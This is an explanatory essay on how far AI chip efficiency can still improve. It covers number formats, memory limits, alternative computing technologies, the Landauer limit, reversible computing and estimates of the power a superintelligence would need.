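Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the same period, less than speed did, so each chip now draws about four times as much power. These figures compare 32-bit operations in 2012 with 4-bit operations in 2024. If using fewer bits and skipping zeros raised efficiency as much as they raised speed, all other changes made chips only about 20 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling every 2.8 years.

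The table probably understates what smaller transistors contributed. Nvidia reports 208 billion transistors for the B200 and 7.1 billion for the K20X, which had roughly a third of the silicon area. The B200 therefore fits about ten times as many transistors into each square millimetre, which makes room for the specialised circuits.

Using fewer bits per number helps because the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures, which come from an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2. Shorter numbers also take less memory and less energy to move. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and halving its length twice more leaves a single bit. If those two halvings brought gains at the same rate as earlier ones, and AI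 models still worked, they would add about another factor of ten.

4-bit numbers are now in practical use. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the company's 4-bit format made training a large model 1.9 times as fast as 8 bits did, and tripled peak speed when running models. Converting DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to 4 changed its scores by about one point on two tests and raised its score by two points on a third. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, the standard version of DeepSeek V4 mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. There may be little room to reduce precision further, though. In one comparison that Nvidia cites, a rival 4-bit format needed 36 per cent more training data to reach the same result.

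Specialised instructions have reduced the share of energy that processors use on overhead. Before a processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the useful work. Newer chips have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, doing 110 to 160 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead. The overhead is now about a fifth of the useful work, so removing it entirely would save less than a quarter of the energy.

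Skipping zeros works in a similar way. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to double their peak speed when two of every four weights in a model are zero. Dally wants to skip more, but a model that loses too many weights becomes less accurate. Each die, the piece of silicon on which a manufacturer prints a circuit, is already as large as the printing machines allow, so Nvidia joined two to make the B200. Larger packages like this do not improve efficiency, because adding dies takes more silicon and more power.

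The table counts the arithmetic a chip could do if data always arrived on time, so it leaves out memory. Reading a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules in Dally's figures, over 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Hennessy (2026) notes that doing many things in parallel can hide memory's delay but not the limit on its bandwidth, the amount of data it delivers per second.

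The step from the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022, to the B200 shows how much now depends on these one-off gains. Peak speed rose fivefold. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled it, and adding a second die doubled it again. Everything else added 25 per cent. Memory bandwidth rose only 2.4 times, from 3.4 to 8 terabytes per second, but memory could deliver 4.7 times as many numbers per second because each was half as long. Once numbers stop getting shorter, bandwidth will have to rise as fast as arithmetic speed.

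In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt reports Dally's view that engineers must invent new techniques for each processor, whereas a generation ago they could rely on transistors getting smaller and faster. Dally expected about another tenfold gain from skipping more zeros, using better number formats and moving data less. This forecast, which comes from a company that sells the chips, amounts to 3.3 doublings, compared with more than 12 in the previous 12 years.

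### Building upwards

Manufacturers already build some chips in three dimensions. SK Hynix makes flash memory with 321 layers of cells, and AI processors use stacks of memory chips placed beside them. Memory is easier to stack than processors because only a small part of it is active at any moment, so it gives off little heat.

Heat leaves a chip through its surface. An H100 draws 700 watts, or nearly 90 watts for each square centimetre of the processor. A stack of ten such processors would give off about 900 watts through the same square centimetre. In 1981, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease removed 790 watts per square centimetre by pumping water through tiny channels cut into silicon, but the silicon became 71 degrees hotter than the incoming water. With ordinary cooling, each processor in a stack of ten could use only about a tenth of the power. Stacking saves space and shortens wires,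 but it does not reduce the energy a transistor needs to switch.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Kurzweil's cubic inch of nanotube circuitry. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he put its computing power at up to 100 million times that of the human brain, well below the figure in his 2007 talk. With cooling as good as Tuckerman and Pease's on all six faces, which total about 39 square centimetres, the cube could give off 30 kilowatts. To do the computing of 100 million brains on that power, it would have to be about 40,000 times as efficient as a 12-watt brain. Coolant flowing through the cube would remove more heat, but the channels would take space from the circuits. Markov points out a similar problem with connections, because the number of links to the outside grows with a chip's surface while the amount of circuitry grows with its volume.

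In 2022, AMD put a layer of extra memory on top of one of its desktop processors and reported that it ran games about 15 per cent faster, but the stacked version ran at a base speed of 3.4 gigahertz instead of 3.8 to keep voltage and temperature within limits. In 2024, AMD put the memory underneath so that the hot processor sat closer to the cooler. Chipmakers plan to stack transistors from the early 2030s, but only in two layers.

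### Light, memory and analogue circuits

Optical links replace copper wires between chips with light, which loses little energy over distance. Kressel says modules that put lasers and optical fibre next to a chip use less power and carry data faster. In 2025, Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optics and claimed that their links used 3.5 times less power than plug-in modules. This saving applies only to moving data, so if links use a tenth of a data centre's electricity, it cuts the total by 7 per cent. Light is also a poor replacement for transistors, because most optical components can't be much smaller than the light's wavelength, which is more than a thousand nanometres.

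Computing inside memory reduces the time and energy spent fetching data. IBM's NorthPole chip, described in 2023, spreads memory among its processing units and uses no external memory. On a standard image-recognition network, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU from a comparable manufacturing generation. But it holds only about 200 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the B200's external memory, so a large language model would have to be split across many such chips, which would have to exchange data. Samsung took a less radical approach in 2021 by adding small processors to memory chips. It claimed that this doubled performance and cut energy use by 70 per cent on tasks that suited the design.

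Analogue chips go further by using the physical properties of their circuits to do arithmetic. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the wires that join the cells add up the currents. In 2023, IBM researchers used a chip with 35 million such cells for speech recognition and reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. A tiny digital test chip that Dally describes reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule on a language model. The digital chip had the advantage of a more advanced manufacturing process, but its result still shows how far ordinary circuits can improve while the alternatives mature. Noise, drifting conductances and the need to convert signals to digital form and back reduce the analogue advantage. Markov wrote in 2014 that proposals for analogue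 processors rarely explain how they would scale up or run for long periods without errors.

Brain-like chips send short pulses between artificial neurons, so inactive parts use little energy. The largest such system, Intel's Hala Point from 2024, has 1,152 chips and up to 1.15 billion neurons, and Intel claims it can perform more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. The design works best when few neurons are active, but today's leading AI models activate large parts of their networks at every step. Researchers have no way to train pulse-based networks that perform as well.

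New channel materials are the furthest from use. In 2019, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 carbon nanotube transistors. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor from about 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors, and it ran at around a thousand cycles per second. Neither has shown a gain over silicon in a complete system, and the B200 has more than ten million times as many transistors as either. The main difficulty is making billions of transistors from these materials without defects.

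We can't rank the technologies from these results, because they come from different tasks, number formats and manufacturing generations, and mostly from the companies that built the chips. NorthPole's 25-fold gain is the most impressive, but the chip still uses silicon transistors, arranged differently. Nobody has yet shown a sixth technology that beats silicon at large-scale AI work.

### Are hardware gains nearly exhausted?

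Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who developed widely used methods for running AI with fewer bits, thinks the remaining gains are small. His target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do everything people can. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Useful computing requires moving data, and the cost of movement rises steeply with distance. Smaller transistors reduce the cost of arithmetic more than the cost of movement.
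2. GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, designers have added features that work once, such as faster memory and 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.
3. Number formats are now close to the best possible, so further changes will trade memory against speed.
4. Better connections within racks of GPUs still matter, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. Steady improvement in AI needs exponentially growing computation. Better GPUs used to supply much of it, but now the cost has to grow instead.
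6. So AI has one or two more years of growth through scale, and a superintelligence could not escape the same limits.

The small 25 per cent residue in the B200 supports the second step, but its date of 2018 looks too early. In Dally's figures, the V100 of 2017 did 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H100 did a thousand trillion, without skipping zeros. That is eight times as many with the same number of bits. The V100 drew 300 watts and the H100 draws 700, so efficiency rose 3.4 times. (Dettmers was writing about performance for the money, and prices rose too.)

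Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, began shipping in August 2026. According to the company's launch figures, each package performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training, compared with 10,000 trillion for the B200's generation. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors, but the 3.5-fold gain doesn't come from shorter numbers or extra dies, since both figures are for 4-bit operations and both packages contain two large dies. Dettmers was therefore too pessimistic about peak speed for at least one more generation. He did expect memory to improve, and Rubin's has 2.75 times the bandwidth.

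Nvidia's figures are weaker evidence on energy and cost because they measure peak speed per package, and a package that draws more power can be faster without being more efficient. Designers can also raise 4-bit speed by giving 4-bit circuits a larger share of the chip, but this too works only until the share is large. Nvidia also does not always count GPUs the same way. SemiAnalysis noted that the company planned to start counting dies instead of packages with Rubin, which would have relabelled a 72-GPU rack as a 144-GPU one without any change to the hardware.

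SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* tests the fourth step directly by comparing Nvidia's B300 chips with a rack that links 72 chips of the same generation. When each user received 70 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, a million tokens cost four cents on the B300 and one cent on the rack. At 151 tokens per second, they cost 12 cents on the B300 and 18 cents on the rack. Better connections can therefore still cut costs by a factor of four, but only for some uses. This agrees with Dettmers's view that racks matter, but does not show when the gains will end.

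Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that the figure is often below 10 per cent when companies run finished models. He also argued that today's models reflect older hardware, since companies trained them before the newest and largest clusters were available.

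At least one case supports Fu's 20 per cent utilisation figure. Nesov quotes Meta's announcement that its Llama 4 Behemoth model trained at 390 trillion operations per second on each GPU. That is 19.5 per cent of an H100's peak for 8-bit arithmetic, but 39 per cent of its 16-bit peak. Low utilisation partly reflects that chips' advertised speed has risen faster than the speed researchers can get out of them. Dettmers makes a similar point about data movement.

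The gain from using chips more fully is also limited, since going from 20 per cent to full use would give a factor of five and laboratories are unlikely to get all of it. When companies run finished models, much of the unused capacity is due to slow memory. A B200 can do about 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, not counting any speed-up from skipping zeros. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, and writing text for one user takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or four operations per byte. The chip would therefore need to serve about 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Better software can group users together, but some of the data is separate for each user and still has to be read.

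The two men disagree less than their titles suggest. Dettmers describes how close chips are to their limit, while Fu describes how far below it most programs run. Both can be right, in which case AI perhaps has a few more doublings to gain from software that uses existing chips better. In The MAD Podcast's debate *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents can already help write the difficult programs that control GPUs, which could make those doublings come sooner.

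Dettmers's evidence about GPUs is not enough to establish his conclusion about superintelligence, which also assumes that software improves too slowly to make up for stalled hardware and that nobody finds a better design than the GPU. He calls the Transformer close to physically optimal, but gives no calculation of the optimum.

### More chips instead of better ones

If chips stop improving, companies can still buy more of them. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplications that different chips can do at the same time. Dally estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grew about ten-million-fold in 12 years. A single chip became at most 5,000 times as fast, so at least a factor of 2,000, or nearly half of the doublings, came from using more chips and running them for longer.

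Using more chips also makes room for larger models. In 2023, Dally estimated that one copy of GPT-4 needed 20 GPUs just to store its weights. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, while a rack of 72 B200-generation chips has nearly 14 terabytes.

Using more chips is an imperfect replacement for making each chip faster, because chips working on one task have to wait for each other. If 1 per cent of the work cannot be shared between chips, a thousand chips finish it 91 times as fast as one chip, and no number of chips can finish it more than 100 times as fast. Networks add further delays. Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan* reports that without good networking, a job able to use 1,000 GPUs may be limited to ten, and that in a cluster of 100,000 something is always broken. Separate copies of an AI system avoid most of these problems because they can work on different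 tasks. Extra chips can therefore add many more AI researchers, but they do much less to make each one think faster.

Adding more chips of the same kind raises power use roughly in proportion to the computation gained. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 11.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 GPUs need about 140 megawatts, not counting cooling. Ten times the computation would take a million GPUs and 1.4 gigawatts. If the chips were ten times as efficient instead, the original 140 megawatts would be enough.

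Companies can save some power by running chips slowly. Energy per switch falls with the square of the voltage, and a slower chip can use a lower voltage. Markov notes that spreading work over slower processors saves energy as long as dividing it up adds little overhead. Dally's test chip runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts and 152 to 1,760 megahertz. If the lowest speed goes with the lowest voltage, 12 slow copies do the work of one fast chip using about a fifth of the switching energy. Leakage reduces the saving, and the buyer has to pay for 12 chips instead of one.

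## What is the least energy a computation can use?

At room temperature, erasing one bit of information releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat in any machine. A conventional computer working close to this limit could do about three million times as much arithmetic per joule as present AI chips. The efficiency of CMOS chips will probably stop improving far short of that, at perhaps a hundred times today's level. The limit applies only to operations that lose information, and computers can in principle avoid most of those.

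### The heat released by erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed the limit in 1961. It follows from the definition of entropy. A system with W equally likely states has entropy S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

1. A memory cell holds 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. A reset sets the cell to 0, whatever it held before. Only one state remains, so its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero.
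3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q is at least kT ln 2.

**Landauer limit = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin**

The argument does not depend on transistors, so the limit applies to any kind of switch. Cooling the computer does not help much either. At 4 kelvin the limit is 75 times lower, but even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy pumping the heat into a room at 300 kelvin to bring the total back up to the room-temperature figure.

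Physicists took about fifty years to test the limit. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a memory made from a glass bead in water, two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A laser beam flicked rapidly between two points and so created two traps, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, dragged the bead towards 0, and raised the barrier again. They worked out the heat from the bead's movements, since it was far too small for a thermometer. It fell as they pulled more slowly:

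**heat ≈ (0.69 + 8.15/τ) × kT**

Here τ is the length of the pull in seconds. A ten-second pull released about twice as much heat as the Landauer limit. Fitting the first number to the data as well gave 0.72, close to the theoretical ln 2, or 0.693.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, measured 0.71 ± 0.03 kT with better control over the traps. They also ran a version that erased nothing, in which they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but left the particle free to end up on either side. The work needed for very slow cycles then fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, which is strong evidence that the work is needed because information is lost, not because the particle is moved. The limit of kT ln 2 applies only to the average work, and some single erasures needed less because random collisions pushed the particle the right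 way.

These memories were extremely slow, with cycles lasting many seconds. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) describes an electronic device that stores a bit as the position of a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a superconductor. Operating it as a memory would take more energy than the Landauer limit, but within the same order of magnitude.

### From erasures to arithmetic

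The limit in FLOP per joule depends on how many bits each arithmetic operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, start from 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They estimate that present chips achieve about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or 21.5 doublings.

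The figure of 10 is low for any circuit engineers would build today. A standard 8-bit multiplier contains 64 AND gates and 56 small adders. Nearly all of these lose information, because their inputs cannot be worked out from their outputs. If each loses about one bit, a multiplication erases about 120 bits. Real chips also have control circuits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that an efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the range for 8 bits would be 120 to 12,000 transistors.

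| Erasures per 8-bit operation | Ceiling (FLOP per joule) | Doublings above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Davidson and colleagues) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 21.5 |
| 120 (bare multiplier) | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 17.9 |
| 12,000 (with heavy overhead) | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 11.3 |

However, 10 is not a true minimum. Neural networks mostly multiply a weight by an input and add the result to a running total. If the weight and input stay in memory, a computer can recover the old total by subtracting their product. This arithmetic therefore need not lose any bits if it is exact, though rounding the total does lose some. The estimate of 10 fits a machine that clears up its intermediate results without erasing them but still discards one of its two inputs. Davidson and colleagues call their essay a rough research note, and its ceiling is best read as a round number for a very good conventional computer.

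The figure for present chips also depends on the number format. Nvidia's B200 does 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and draws about a kilowatt, which gives 10¹³ FLOP per joule. It does half as many operations with 8-bit numbers, so the comparison uses a limit for 8-bit operations but a chip figure for 4-bit ones. The newer Rubin is 3.5 times as fast at 4 bits. Assuming a package draws two kilowatts, its efficiency is about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Counted the same way, a 4-bit operation would erase about 5 bits, so the limit is 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, and 21.7 doublings remain. Using the 4-bit limit raises the number of doublings, and using the newer chip lowers it by roughly the same amount.

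### Why reliable switches need more energy

A switch that used only kT ln 2 would be useless, because heat would flip a bit behind an energy barrier of that height about half the time. The chance of a flip is e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E, the same rule that governs leakage in transistors.

If a tenth of the B200's 208 billion transistors switch two billion times a second, the chip performs about 10²⁷ switches a year. To keep the expected number of random errors to one a year, the barrier has to be about kT × ln 10²⁷, or 62 kT, which is 90 times the Landauer limit. AI models can tolerate some errors in their arithmetic, but errors in a chip's control circuits could crash the program.

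Erasing a bit can dissipate little energy even when the barrier between its two states is high. Jun and colleagues used a barrier of 13 kT, but a slow erasure dissipated only 0.71 kT because they raised and lowered the barrier gradually. CMOS circuits waste energy because they switch abruptly. They store a bit as electric charge, and to change a 1 into a 0 they connect the charge to a lower voltage and let it rush out.

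Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, modelled erasure in DRAM, the main type of computer memory, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. At capacitance C and voltage V, abruptly erasing a 1 releases ½CV² of energy and erasing a 0 releases none, for an average of ¼CV². For the very small capacitor in their model, this average is about 22 kT at 0.08 volts. At one volt it would be nearly 4,000 kT, more than 5,000 times the Landauer limit.

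Lowering the voltage gradually would avoid much of this loss, but not all of it. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (*Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, 2025) built a silicon DRAM cell and counted single electrons entering and leaving it at room temperature. Even when they operated it so slowly that speed no longer mattered, the cell always released more heat than the Landauer limit, and the excess grew as they made erasure more reliable. At one setting, their formulas imply about 4.3 kT of heat and one failure in about 700 erasures.

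Shimizu and colleagues traced the excess to the design of the cell. The glass bead could rest in either of two traps, one for each value of the bit, but a capacitor at a given voltage settles at only one level of charge. To store two values, the circuit has to trap charge away from that level. When the transistor opens to erase the bit, the charge falls back and releases heat, however slowly engineers carry out the erasure. Since most electronic circuits consist of transistors and capacitors, the team expects the same constraint to apply widely.

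### How much further CMOS can go

Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency that CMOS could ever reach. They split the energy of an operation into two parts:

- energy of switching = energy per switch × number of switches
- energy of wires = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

None of these quantities is known exactly, so the paper uses a range for each. For the energy per switch, it starts from the Landauer limit, adds one to two orders of magnitude for reliability, and compares the result with earlier estimates.

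| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches (and wires) per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The highest capacitance is the present value, which had not changed in 15 years of industry roadmaps, and the lowest assumes a tenfold improvement. With every value in the middle of its range, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so better transistors alone could at most halve the total. Ho and colleagues also found leakage too small to matter in most cases.

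They then drew values from the ranges many times, allowing for possible links between them. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. To compare this with Nvidia's H100, which they rated at 16 bits, they divided the bound by 16 because 16-bit operations need larger multipliers. The adjusted bound was 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings.

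The share of this gain that chipmakers have used up since 2023 depends on the number format. The table uses peak speeds and the same power figures as before.

| Chip | Format | FLOP per joule | Gain left before the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 times |
| B200 | 16-bit | about 2.5 × 10¹² | about 120 times |
| B200 | 4-bit | about 10¹³ | about 470 times |
| Rubin, at an assumed 2 kilowatts | 4-bit | about 1.8 × 10¹³ | about 270 times |

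At 16 bits, the B200 used about 0.8 of the 7.7 doublings. The 4-bit rows show more room for improvement because halving the length of the numbers only doubles a real chip's speed, while the bound is based on a fourfold drop in energy per operation. If Rubin's gain over the B200 at 4 bits also holds at 16 bits, chipmakers have used about 1.6 doublings in total, and a factor of nearly 70 remains. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the bound.

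In the earlier example, where AI systems improve chips in rounds of at least three months, a ceiling of 7.7 doublings would end growth after 4.7 years instead of 8.1, with chips 200 times as good instead of three million times. To get the rest of the gain, engineers would have to replace CMOS as Ho and colleagues define it. Their definition excludes reversible circuits, analogue computing, computing inside memory and carbon nanotubes. Their bound is therefore a limit of present technology, although they used thermodynamics to derive it.

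The bound also limits how cheap computing can get at a given electricity price. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar could buy at most about 1.7 × 10²³ 4-bit operations, even if the chips were free. In 2023, computing was far from that limit, since an H100 chip cost about $30,000 and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

The estimate for CMOS includes only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. In a real processor, numbers have to travel much further. Ho and colleagues collected typical energies, given here in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules):

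| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 fJ |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Moving one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 fJ |
| Reading one bit from external memory | about 5,000 fJ |

The last three rows are for single bits. Moving a 16-bit number across the chip takes about 64 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it, and reading it from external memory takes over 500 times as much.

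A signal has to charge or discharge the whole length of a wire. Chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, almost regardless of how thin they are, so a wire that crosses the chip needs as much energy as before, even though smaller transistors need less to switch. At 0.7 volts, charging a centimetre of wire wastes about half a picojoule, which is close to the 600 femtojoules in the table and more than 150 million times the Landauer limit.

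Chips avoid much of this energy use by using each number they fetch many times, which is easy when they multiply large blocks of numbers. But as arithmetic becomes more energy-efficient, they need to reuse each number more. If a 4-bit operation used as little energy as the CMOS bound allows, reading one 4-bit number from today's external memory would use as much energy as 94,000 operations. Chips could not approach the bound in practice unless memory and wiring also improved enormously.

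No comparable physical law requires communication to use a lot of energy. Moving a bit does not erase it, so the Landauer limit does not apply. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which charge passed through a resistor without any loss of information and released much less energy than kT ln 2. Moving data uses a lot of energy because it involves charging long wires quickly, so this too is a limit of the technology.

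### Computing without erasing

An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. A Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping the inputs. It has three inputs, a, b and c, and flips c only if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up holding "a AND b".

| a, b | AND gate | Toffoli gate, with c = 0 |
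|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Every entry in the last column is different, so each output corresponds to exactly one input. Applying the gate a second time restores the original values. Engineers can build any logic circuit from such gates, an approach called reversible computing.

A long calculation with reversible gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy that the gates save. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can avoid this by running the calculation, copying the answer, and then running the calculation backwards, which returns the intermediate results to their starting values without erasing anything. The computer then has to erase only the answer and the original input, once they are no longer needed. This method takes about twice as many steps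 and requires extra memory during the calculation.

Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also moves its charge gently. Switching a voltage on abruptly wastes ½CV² each time a capacitor charges. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, and the resistance in the circuit is R, the loss is about:

**energy lost = (RC/t) × CV²**

This holds when t is much longer than RC, the circuit's natural response time. When t is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the loss from abrupt switching. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. The power supply has to take the charge back at the end of each cycle and reuse it in the next.

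The formula also shows that saving energy this way means computing more slowly. Halving the clock speed halves the energy per operation, and because the chip also does half as many operations per second, its power falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British start-up Vaire, gave FirstPrinciples this factor of four, but for energy use rather than power. As with ordinary chips run slowly, the same work then needs more chips, and cutting total power a thousandfold would take a thousand times as many. Leakage ends the savings even sooner. In their model of SRAM, Chen and Limmer found that energy use is lowest at a certain speed and rises if the memory runs any slower.

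Reversible computing can therefore weaken the argument that a singularity would need ever more energy, but it increases the need for hardware. It would suit a society that has plenty of chip factories but too little electricity.

Vaire tested its Ice River test chip in August 2025 and found that it used about 30 per cent less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in EE Times, reports results for two circuits. A conventional driver used 1.77 times as much energy as Ice River's on a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 times as much on an adder, a circuit that adds numbers. The adder result is a saving of 29 per cent, which agrees with the Science News figure. Simulations had predicted a ratio of 2, in line with Vaire's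 claim in May 2025 that it could halve the electricity for many computations. Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune at the time that nobody had independently verified that claim.

A ratio of 1.41 is half a doubling. Ice River also uses a "22 nm" process, which is over a decade old. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept the chip's logic simple to concentrate on the power supply. The team's second chip is supposed to compete with ordinary designs on performance and area as well. Mike Frank, who built reversible test systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, told Science News that Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recycles energy, and that either one saves little energy without the other. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, considers it "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than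 anything before it. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, has also developed fully adiabatic circuits and made a test chip.

Ice River ran at 500 megahertz, so there is now some evidence that energy recovery works in ordinary silicon at useful speeds. But no reversible chip has come anywhere near the Landauer limit, and a 30 per cent saving on an adder is weak evidence about whether one ever will.

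### Computing with noise

Many AI methods need random samples, for example to generate images. An ordinary chip uses energy to suppress the random thermal motion of its electrons, then uses more to calculate numbers that look random. A thermodynamic chip instead lets heat make its circuits fluctuate and uses the fluctuations as the samples.

Two start-ups lead this work. Extropic claimed in 2025 that its design could match GPUs on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy, but the figure comes from a model of the hardware, not measurements of a complete system. Normal Computing has made a chip called CN101, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency presented in March 2026 in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip*. The agency promotes this line of research, so its announcement is not an independent test. Even if the savings are real, they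 would apply first to tasks that are mainly sampling, whereas much of the work in today's language models is ordinary multiplication.

### Quantum limits on speed

Physics also limits how fast a computer can run, even if it wastes no energy. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with energy E can go through at most 4E/h distinct steps per second, where h is Planck's constant, or about 6 × 10³³ steps per second for each joule. Bremermann's limit, an older result of the same kind, allows about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass, E = mc², and got 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its contents would be as hot as a nuclear explosion. These limits depend on the energy a computer contains, whereas the dispute is about the energy it uses up. They are also more than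 30 orders of magnitude above the speed of a Rubin package, so heat, wiring and manufacturing would constrain any plausible machine long before these limits did.

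## Would a superintelligence need more power than the world can supply?

Present AI chips would need between about 13 watts and 130 kilowatts to do as much computation as a human brain. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, enough to run a great many artificial minds. Several critics have nevertheless calculated that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would need more power than the world can supply. Their figures are high mainly because they assume that a machine must copy the inner workings of neurons to match a brain's abilities.

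### From a simulated mouse brain to 8 billion human ones

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its cells and molecules. Their calculation has five steps:

1. The project's supercomputer drew about 270 kilowatts while simulating 10 million neurons.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts.
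3. The simulation needed more than eight hours to cover one second of brain activity. To keep pace with a real brain, it would have to run 30,000 times faster, which multiplies the power by 30,000.
4. A superintelligence would have to outperform human society, which has 8 billion brains.
5. It would have to do so by a factor of about three, since a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

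They combine these into one formula:

**power of a superintelligence = power of a brain × f × G × s**

Here f is how many times more efficient a brain is than a computer, G is the number of brains to outperform, and s is the margin of superiority. With 12 watts for a brain, 2.7 × 10¹³ for f, 8 billion for G and 3 for s, the power required is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or 2 per cent of the Sun's output. If the machine only has to beat one person, G is 1 and the requirement falls to 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is still about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, which the paper puts at 1.2 × 10¹² watts.

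The value of f contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million, but the paper uses 900 million before correcting for speed. Fixing this divides both answers by four. The one-brain figure is still 200 times American capacity, so the error does not affect the conclusion.

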